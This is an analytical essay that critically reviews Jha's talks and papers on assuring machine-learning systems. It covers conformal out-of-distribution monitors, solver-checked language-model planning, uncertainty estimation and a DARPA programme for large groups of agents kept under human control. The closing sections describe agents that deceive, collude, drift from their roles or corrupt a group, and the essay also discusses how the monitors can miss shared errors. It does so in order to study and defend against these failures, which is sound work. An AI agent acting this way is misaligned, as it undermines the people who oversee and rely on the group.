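Jha was less enthusiastic about such methods in 2020. Jha and colleagues then thought it prudent to check for unfamiliar inputs and odd attributions, but noted that changing a few pixels can often defeat these checks, which "do not contribute greatly to assurance". In the lecture, Jha relies on them more heavily and does not answer that objection.

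### Limiting false alarms

Each of these methods produces a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the alarm goes off. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using a calibration set, a collection of familiar inputs that the developers have kept out of training. The monitor compares the new input's score with the calibration scores and computes

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration scores).

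Suppose two of 99 calibration scores equal or exceed the new input's score. Then p = 3/100. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so a p of 0.03 or less occurs at most 3 percent of the time. A monitor that flags every input with p ≤ 0.05 therefore falsely flags at most 5 percent of familiar inputs.

Jha's example of this approach is *iDECODe* (2022), by Kaur and others. It transforms the input, for instance by rotating a picture, and checks whether the model's response changes as it does for familiar inputs. The method guarantees only a limit on false detections, although Jha presents it under the heading of guarantees on detection.

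No single score works well for every kind of unfamiliar input, so it makes sense to use several. But their false alarms add up. If five independent tests each have a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

Adding the scores together doesn't solve the problem. In an example that Jha used at the 2025 summer school, two scores both average 0 on familiar inputs. On a certain kind of unfamiliar input, one shifts up by 1 and the other down by 1, so their sum has exactly the same distribution as before. If each score normally varies with a standard deviation of 1, two separate tests, each with a 2.5 percent false-alarm rate, would catch only about 17 percent of these inputs. A single test on the sum with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would catch just 5 percent.

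Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a paper that Jha co-wrote, give a rule for combining any number of scores, K, while keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen level α:

1. Compute a conformal p for each score and sort the results from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with α · i / (K · C), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).
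3. Flag the input if any p is at or below its threshold.

The scores depend on each other because they all come from the same input, and the sum in C allows for this. The factor 1 + ε allows for a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance. With five scores, α = 0.10 and ε = 1, the thresholds run from 0.0044 to 0.0219. The input with p = 0.03 would no longer raise an alarm, even if all five scores gave that value.

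Magesh and colleagues tested the rule on two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using four other image collections as unfamiliar inputs. With false alarms limited to 10 percent, the combined method detected between 94.57 and 98.00 percent of the unfamiliar images. One of the individual scores, used alone, detected between 42.40 and 96.89 percent, depending on the network and the images.

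But a false-alarm rate of 10 percent is far too high for a car. At ten images a second, it would mean one false alarm a second on average. Limiting false alarms to one a day would require an α of about 1.2 in a million. With five scores, the calibration set would then need nearly 20 million images before a single score could trigger the alarm on its own. Combining evidence from successive images should help, and Jha's group has extended its methods to video. *An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Zou and Liu, 2025) treats the inputs as a continuing series of tests and limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

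### Missed dangers

A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy any limit on false alarms. Magesh and colleagues say that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without knowing something about the unfamiliar inputs that might arise. Their own detection rates are measurements on particular sets of images. In a harder test, one method in the 2022 lecture was trained on 20 classes of object and tested on 180 new ones. It scored 73.26 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while the best earlier method on the slide scored 64.7.

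*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) gives one reason for this. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, and these may not separate new objects from old ones. Dietterich describes a network that had learned six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Many images from the other four landed among the known classes in the network's internal representation, so a detector that relies on that representation can't tell those images from known ones.

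The false-alarm guarantee also has limits. *iDECODe* bounds the false-alarm rate only on average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn, so the rate could be higher with the set they actually have. Magesh and colleagues strengthen this to a bound that holds, with high probability, for the particular set in use. But the rate is still an average over inputs. If bicycles are 1 percent of the data, a monitor could flag every bicycle and add only one percentage point to its false-alarm rate.

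The guarantee also assumes that the calibration data resemble the inputs the system receives in operation. If all the calibration images come from dry days, a light drizzle that the network handles well could set off far more alarms than the guarantee allows. Recalibrating on rainy images would fix that, but someone would first have to notice the problem and collect the images.

### Two other answers

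Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of the 2020 design but give it a smaller role. In the 2025 revision of their report, they say that predictive perception with a second level of reasoning can justify "modest confidence", which isn't enough for a safety-critical system. They would add a conventional emergency backup that uses no machine learning, and the assurance would come from that backup. The learned monitor would mainly keep the backup from intervening too often. Similarly, nuclear plants have a limitation system designed to keep the reactor within safe bounds so that the emergency shutdown is rarely needed.

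This is a change of emphasis, since Rushby and his co-authors preferred integrated monitors for overall assurance in the 2020 paper. Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that neurosymbolic AI helps much here, because they think combining logic and learning leaves the assurance problems of both in place, even though the two have complementary strengths.

They also make a strong point about shared failures. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 cases, they will fail together once in 100 million only if their failures are independent, and there is no practical way to establish independence to the level that safety requires. Trinity's layers are especially vulnerable to shared failures because they share information. If the bottom layer never detects a pedestrian, the graph has no node for that person, and L2 has no label to check.

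But the backup is only a partial answer for cars, because emergency braking deals mainly with collisions ahead, and one study that Bloomfield and Rushby mention sorted accidents into 37 categories. They recognise that a backup without learned perception may be too crude and suggest using several backups, each for a particular driving situation.

Dietterich gives more responsibility to the people and organisations around the system. Before deployment, he would have engineers use simulation to search for dangerous situations and add them to the training data. Jha's monitors are built around an existing network and don't do this. After deployment, engineers would track anomalies and near misses, find their causes and keep redesigning the system. Dietterich accepts that no method can guarantee to detect everything new, so he wants an organisation that is ready to adapt when something is missed.

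Some near misses are hard to spot. In one of Dietterich's examples, a car is supposed to stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, and does so only because a pedestrian jumps out of the way. A distance check would record no problem. Jha's approach might do better, because the model would probably not have predicted the jump, and that surprise would give engineers a reason to look at the recording.

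## The talks of 2023 to 2026: language models and groups of AI agents

Jha's earlier talks were mostly about networks that steer a vehicle or label what its cameras record. In April 2023 he turned to large foundation models. He took their hallucinations (fluent false statements) as a sign that scale had not eliminated fragility. His *Neuro-symbolic Learning with Large Foundation Models* describes joint work with the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, and its general remedy is still the predictive-processing idea behind Trinity.

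### Propose, check, revise

Two months later, in *Dehallucinating Large Language Models Using Formal Methods Guided Iterative Prompting*, Jha (2023) proposed a more specific remedy, putting a language model in a loop with a formal checker. The model proposes an answer, the checker looks for errors, and the model tries again with the errors added to its prompt. This is much like the method of Jha's doctoral thesis, with a language model as the part that generalises from examples.

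*Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with six numbered blocks. Block 4 sits on block 1, which sits on block 6. Block 2 sits on block 3, and block 5 is alone on the table. The goal is to put block 1 on block 2, block 5 on block 3 and block 6 on block 4. The language model's first plan moved blocks 4 and 1 to the table, but its fifth step was to pick up block 2 from the table, when block 2 was still on block 3. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, identified the first five steps as impossible, so the next prompt ruled out every plan that began with them. In its second plan, the model took block 2 off block 3 first, and the solver accepted it.

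Any plan the loop accepts satisfies the constraints, no matter how unreliable the language model is, but the loop may never accept one. GPT-4 solved 19 of 20 problems with three blocks and only 2 of 20 with ten, though it is unclear whether these counts include the rounds of correction.

Better models would help with that, but not necessarily with mistakes in the constraints. To spare users from writing logic, Jha and colleagues had a language model translate English rules into the solver's language. Their English rule for picking up a block requires the block to be clear and on the table beforehand and in the hand afterwards. It doesn't require the hand to be empty first, so taken literally it would let the arm pick up a block while holding another. One sample problem in their prompt lists all six blocks in a tower as having nothing on top of them, which is true only of the top one. A solver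 can't catch mistakes like these, because it checks plans against the rules it is given.

In 2026 the same pairing worked in mathematics, where AI systems wrote proofs of major results and the proof checker Lean confirmed them. A theorem's formal statement is a complete specification, which engineers seldom have for anything in the physical world.

### DARPA's ANSR programme

DARPA has funded a broader combination of learning and logic at SRI through its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* lists SRI's funding as $5.4 million. DARPA defines a trustworthy system as one that is robust to disturbances and attacks, predictable with respect to some specification, and supported by an assurance framework that uses several kinds of evidence.

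One argument for ANSR is that a simple emergency backup is not enough. It may keep a vehicle safe, but if the network is brittle, the backup will take over so often that the vehicle can't do its job. Retraining the network may not fix the brittleness.

Jha led SRI's team, which had partners at Carnegie Mellon, UCLA and the US Military Academy. In an article about the project, SRI says the ultimate measure of success is human collaborators' trust in the system's decisions. That is a poor measure, because people can trust an unreliable system.

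### "Ready to take a shot"

Jha's talk of 12 May 2025, *Semantic Verification of Foundation Models*, concerns what can go wrong when foundation models work together. Jha imagines several models assessing a person in military gear. One describes the person as ready to take a shot, meaning a photograph. Another reports, with only 30 percent confidence, that the person is holding a gun. The final assessment treats the shot as gunfire, omits the 30 percent figure and concludes that the person is a threat.

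Suppose, using invented numbers, that the remark about a shot, correctly understood, is ten times more likely if the object is a camera than if it is a gun. The odds on a gun then fall from 30:70 to 3:70, or about 4 percent. If the next model instead takes the remark to be about gunfire, and so ten times more likely with a gun, the odds rise to 300:70, or about 81 percent. Even a perfectly calibrated 30 percent doesn't prevent this error if the models mean different things by "shot".

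Jha therefore says that foundation models should quantify the uncertainty of their responses, and that engineers should verify that the models' concepts match each other's and people's. His corrected version of the example doesn't fully meet the first requirement, since it concludes without qualification that there is no threat.

### Uncertainty in language models

One of Jha's methods needs no change to the model. Ask it the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the French capital" count as one answer. If nine answers fall into one group and one into another, the entropy, a standard measure of spread, is

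−0.9 · ln 0.9 − 0.1 · ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33.

Counting ten wordings of the same answer as ten different answers would give an entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 and make the model look far less certain than it is. Jha groups answers by meaning and combines this with conformal prediction, which he had already used to limit false alarms.

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is zero and the method does not flag the error. The method also needs a reliable way to tell whether answers have the same meaning. A program that grouped both senses of "shot" together would hide the disagreement that matters.

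Bayesian low-rank adaptation does change the model. Ordinary low-rank adaptation fine-tunes a model cheaply by leaving each large weight matrix W₀ alone and adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, a paper that Jha co-wrote, put a short list of random numbers s between them:

W = W₀ + B · diag(s) · A

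diag(s) is a matrix with the numbers s along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The main experiments use eight numbers per layer, and training sets an average and a spread for each. To answer a question, the program draws the numbers ten times, producing ten slightly different models, and averages their probabilities. If all ten models give an answer a probability of 95 percent, the average is also 95 percent. If five give it 95 percent and five give it 25 percent, the average is 60 percent, so disagreement lowers the stated confidence.

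In the May 2025 slides, Jha credits this method with "0.76 ECE performance" and 1,792 times fewer additional parameters than the state of the art. ECE is expected calibration error, where lower is better. The 0.76 is probably the ratio of a rival method's error to this method's error. An error of 0.76 would be terrible as a fraction, and as percentage points, the unit in the paper, it would be better than any result Samplawski and colleagues tabulate for their method. The 1,792 comes from a comparison with the rival method, BLoB, on a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge. Samplawski and colleagues describe BLoB's error there as about 1.3 times better, and 1/1.3 is about 0.77. (The published errors, 4.03 and 5.03, give 0.80, but the slides predate the paper's acceptance.) If this reading is right, the method is somewhat worse calibrated than BLoB but adds far fewer parameters.

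The saving is also smaller than it sounds. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took 22.79 GB of memory instead of 23.47, and 1,050 seconds instead of 1,064.

These are some of the calibration errors, in percentage points:

| Test | Model size | Plain fine-tuning | BLoB | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 7 billion | 10.11 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| ARC-Challenge | 32 billion | 5.88 | 5.07 | 5.03 |
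| Undergraduate chemistry | 7 billion | 23.29 | 16.21 | 16.94 |
| Undergraduate physics | 7 billion | 23.22 | 16.93 | 16.29 |

The new method halved the smaller model's error on familiar questions. On the chemistry and physics tests, for which the team had fine-tuned the model on school science, the error stayed at 16 or 17 points. The confidence estimates were therefore much worse on the harder, less familiar questions, where people would need them most.

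The results for the larger model complicate Jha's 2023 claim about scale. Plain fine-tuning left it much better calibrated than the smaller model and slightly beat the new method on two of the six tests. The larger model may still be fragile in other ways. All the tests were multiple-choice, which Samplawski and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Free-form remarks such as "ready to take a shot" are harder to score.

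### Checking what a model means by "wheels"

For his demand about concepts, Jha uses a vision-language model called CLIP, which learned from images and their captions to measure how well a text fits a picture. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, used it to examine ResNet18, a small image classifier:

1. Write several captions for a concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object". CLIP turns each caption into 512 numbers, and their average gives the concept a direction.
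2. Learn a linear map from ResNet18's internal representation of images to CLIP's.
3. For each image, measure the angle between the mapped representation and each concept's direction. A smaller angle means a stronger concept.
4. Test rules such as "wheels > beak", which holds if "wheels" is stronger than "beak".

Six of the 18 concepts in the data, including wheels and metallic, are relevant to trucks. Pairing each of them with each of the other 12 gives 72 rules. Jha reports that rules such as "wheels > beak" and "metallic > mane" usually hold on truck images. The weak rules on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the classifier, include "wheels > tail", "wheels > floppy-ears" and "metallic > long-snout". This suggests that the attacks pushed the network's representation of a truck towards dogs and other animals, which a drop in accuracy alone would not show.

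Mangal and colleagues also used a solver to search for any internal representation that broke a rule but that ResNet18 would still label a truck. The search took seconds because it involved only the network's final, linear layer. It covered a box around the representations of real images, but this box also contains points that no real image produces.

The same rules can serve as a runtime monitor. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) compared each new image's pattern of satisfied rules with the typical patterns for right and wrong answers, and detected errors with about 80 percent accuracy. That accuracy is too low for a classifier that is usually right. ResNet18 made about 327 mistakes per 10,000 test images. If the monitor is right 80 percent of the time on both right and wrong answers, it catches 262 of those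 mistakes but also flags 1,935 correct answers, so only about one alarm in eight is real.

### An unverified reference

At the 2025 summer school, Jha proposed using foundation models "as specification" for smaller models. But nobody has verified the foundation model CLIP, and Mangal and colleagues accept that their proofs hold only for CLIP's interpretation of each concept.

There is still something to gain. People choose the rules, and CLIP supplies only the meaning of words like "wheels", which engineers can test separately on labelled photographs. CLIP also classified 98.79 percent of the test images correctly, against 96.73 percent for ResNet18, so when only one of them is right, it is more often CLIP. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to look for a fault in the smaller model. (The fault could also lie in the map between the two, which accounts for only about 79 percent of the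 variation in CLIP's representations.)

Agreement between two models is much weaker evidence, since both can make the same mistake. In 2026 Jha cited a hypothesis that the internal representations of AI models become more alike as the models improve. He sees this as good news, because a single method of control might then work on many models. But it would also make agreement even weaker evidence that either model is right.

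The talk's title refers to foundation models, but ResNet18 is not one. Mangal and colleagues also ran their checks on CLIP, but they again used CLIP to define the concepts.

Jha's group has had less success finding concepts inside a language model. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so the group trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to separate them. They then swapped one object's concept for another's and checked whether the model's answer changed correctly. Swapping an apple's concept for a chair's, for instance, should change the answer from "plant" to "non-living thing". In tests on categories, the answer changed 46 percent of the time, but to the right answer only 34 percent of the time. The corresponding figures were 47 and 11.66 percent for colours, and 61 and 4.2 percent for textures. These results are from backup slides and a small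 model (1.1 billion parameters), so they may be preliminary, but they suggest that the method was changing something other than the intended concept.

### From logic on top to logic as a tool

Jha's best result from this period came from his group's newer detector of out-of-place objects, which scored 90.82 on a set of images called MIT-OOC. The earlier graph network scored 73.29, and a vision-language model alone scored 23.45. Roy, Cobb and colleagues (2025) report in *Zero-Shot Detection of Out-of-Context Objects using Foundation Models* that the scores measure accuracy and that the newer detector was not trained on MIT-OOC. On another dataset, the newer detector beat the graph network by only 2.4 points, 87.26 to 84.85.

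Jha calls this method neurosymbolic, but the components Roy and colleagues name (GPT-4, a captioning model and an image generator) are all neural networks. The result is good evidence for combining foundation models but weaker evidence for adding logic.

Logic might help more with the failures. In his slides, Jha acknowledges weaknesses in spatial and temporal reasoning as well as quantitative reasoning. His group tested eight vision-language models as monitors for driving rules and found that they had trouble extracting spatial relationships from road scenes, though fine-tuning helped considerably. One rule is that if a car is within 25 metres and the vehicle's own speed is above 25 mph, the vehicle must be braking at the next time step. A program can check this easily once it has the distances. The rule needs revision because, as written, it would make the vehicle brake for a car approaching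 from behind.

In the May 2025 talk, Jha dates Trinity to 2017–2024 and describes a successor called SANSHA, a self-organising group of neural and symbolic agents. Foundation models replace logic programming at the top and do the slow, deliberate reasoning, while symbolic engines become tools they can call. Jha explains the change by saying that the models can handle longer inputs and reason better than before.

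This is a significant concession to progress in language models, and it changes the argument for assurance. In the 2023 loop, the solver examined every plan, whereas a tool in the new design runs only when a model calls it, and works on the problem as the model has stated it. Jha's main safeguard is now to check whether the agents' conclusions are consistent, which can miss mistakes that the agents share.

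### A hundred thousand agents

Jha's DARPA talk of 29 May 2026 takes the idea of a group much further. It describes a programme called Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE), which aims to develop large groups of AI agents that divide up a mission among themselves, without a central planner, and stay under human control. Each agent would have a local component that coordinates with other agents and keeps the agent in its role. Possible uses range from disaster relief to military operations.

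Jha argues that today's groups of agents have several basic weaknesses. Training encourages models to hallucinate when information is ambiguous or contradictory. Agents lose track of their roles over long tasks, and one compromised agent can corrupt the whole group. A central planner becomes a bottleneck as the group grows.

Jha cites two weeks of data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence that uncontrolled groups drift. But according to his slide, people had influenced 54.8 percent of the active agents and only 15.3 percent were autonomous, so Moltbook is a poor test of what an isolated group would do.

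The programme's targets rise in three phases:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Messages between agents | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Agents failed or compromised | 20% (ordinary failures) | 20% (may deceive or collude) | 33% |
| Steps an agent stays in role | 1,000 | 1,000 under attack | 10,000 under attack |

DARPA calls these goals notional, and Jha presents them as a programme manager inviting proposals. They are ambitious because, if lapses are independent, an agent with a 95 percent chance of staying in role for 10,000 steps can lapse only about once every 195,000 steps.

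Tolerating the compromise of 33 percent of agents also wouldn't protect the group from errors that the uncompromised agents share. If most of them misread "shot" in the same way, they could reach a robust but wrong consensus that a photographer is a threat. Jha does want test scenarios that show whether agents combine conflicting evidence or merely amplify what they already believe, which could expose this problem.

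All testing will be in simulation. The solicitation for Jha's programme, dated 10 June 2026, says the testers will simulate compromised agents by instructing them to misbehave, so the results may not carry over to real attacks. Proposals were due on 25 August, and DARPA told bidders to budget for a start on 1 February 2027. On that schedule, the first comparison between the decentralised groups and a centrally managed one would come around September 2027.
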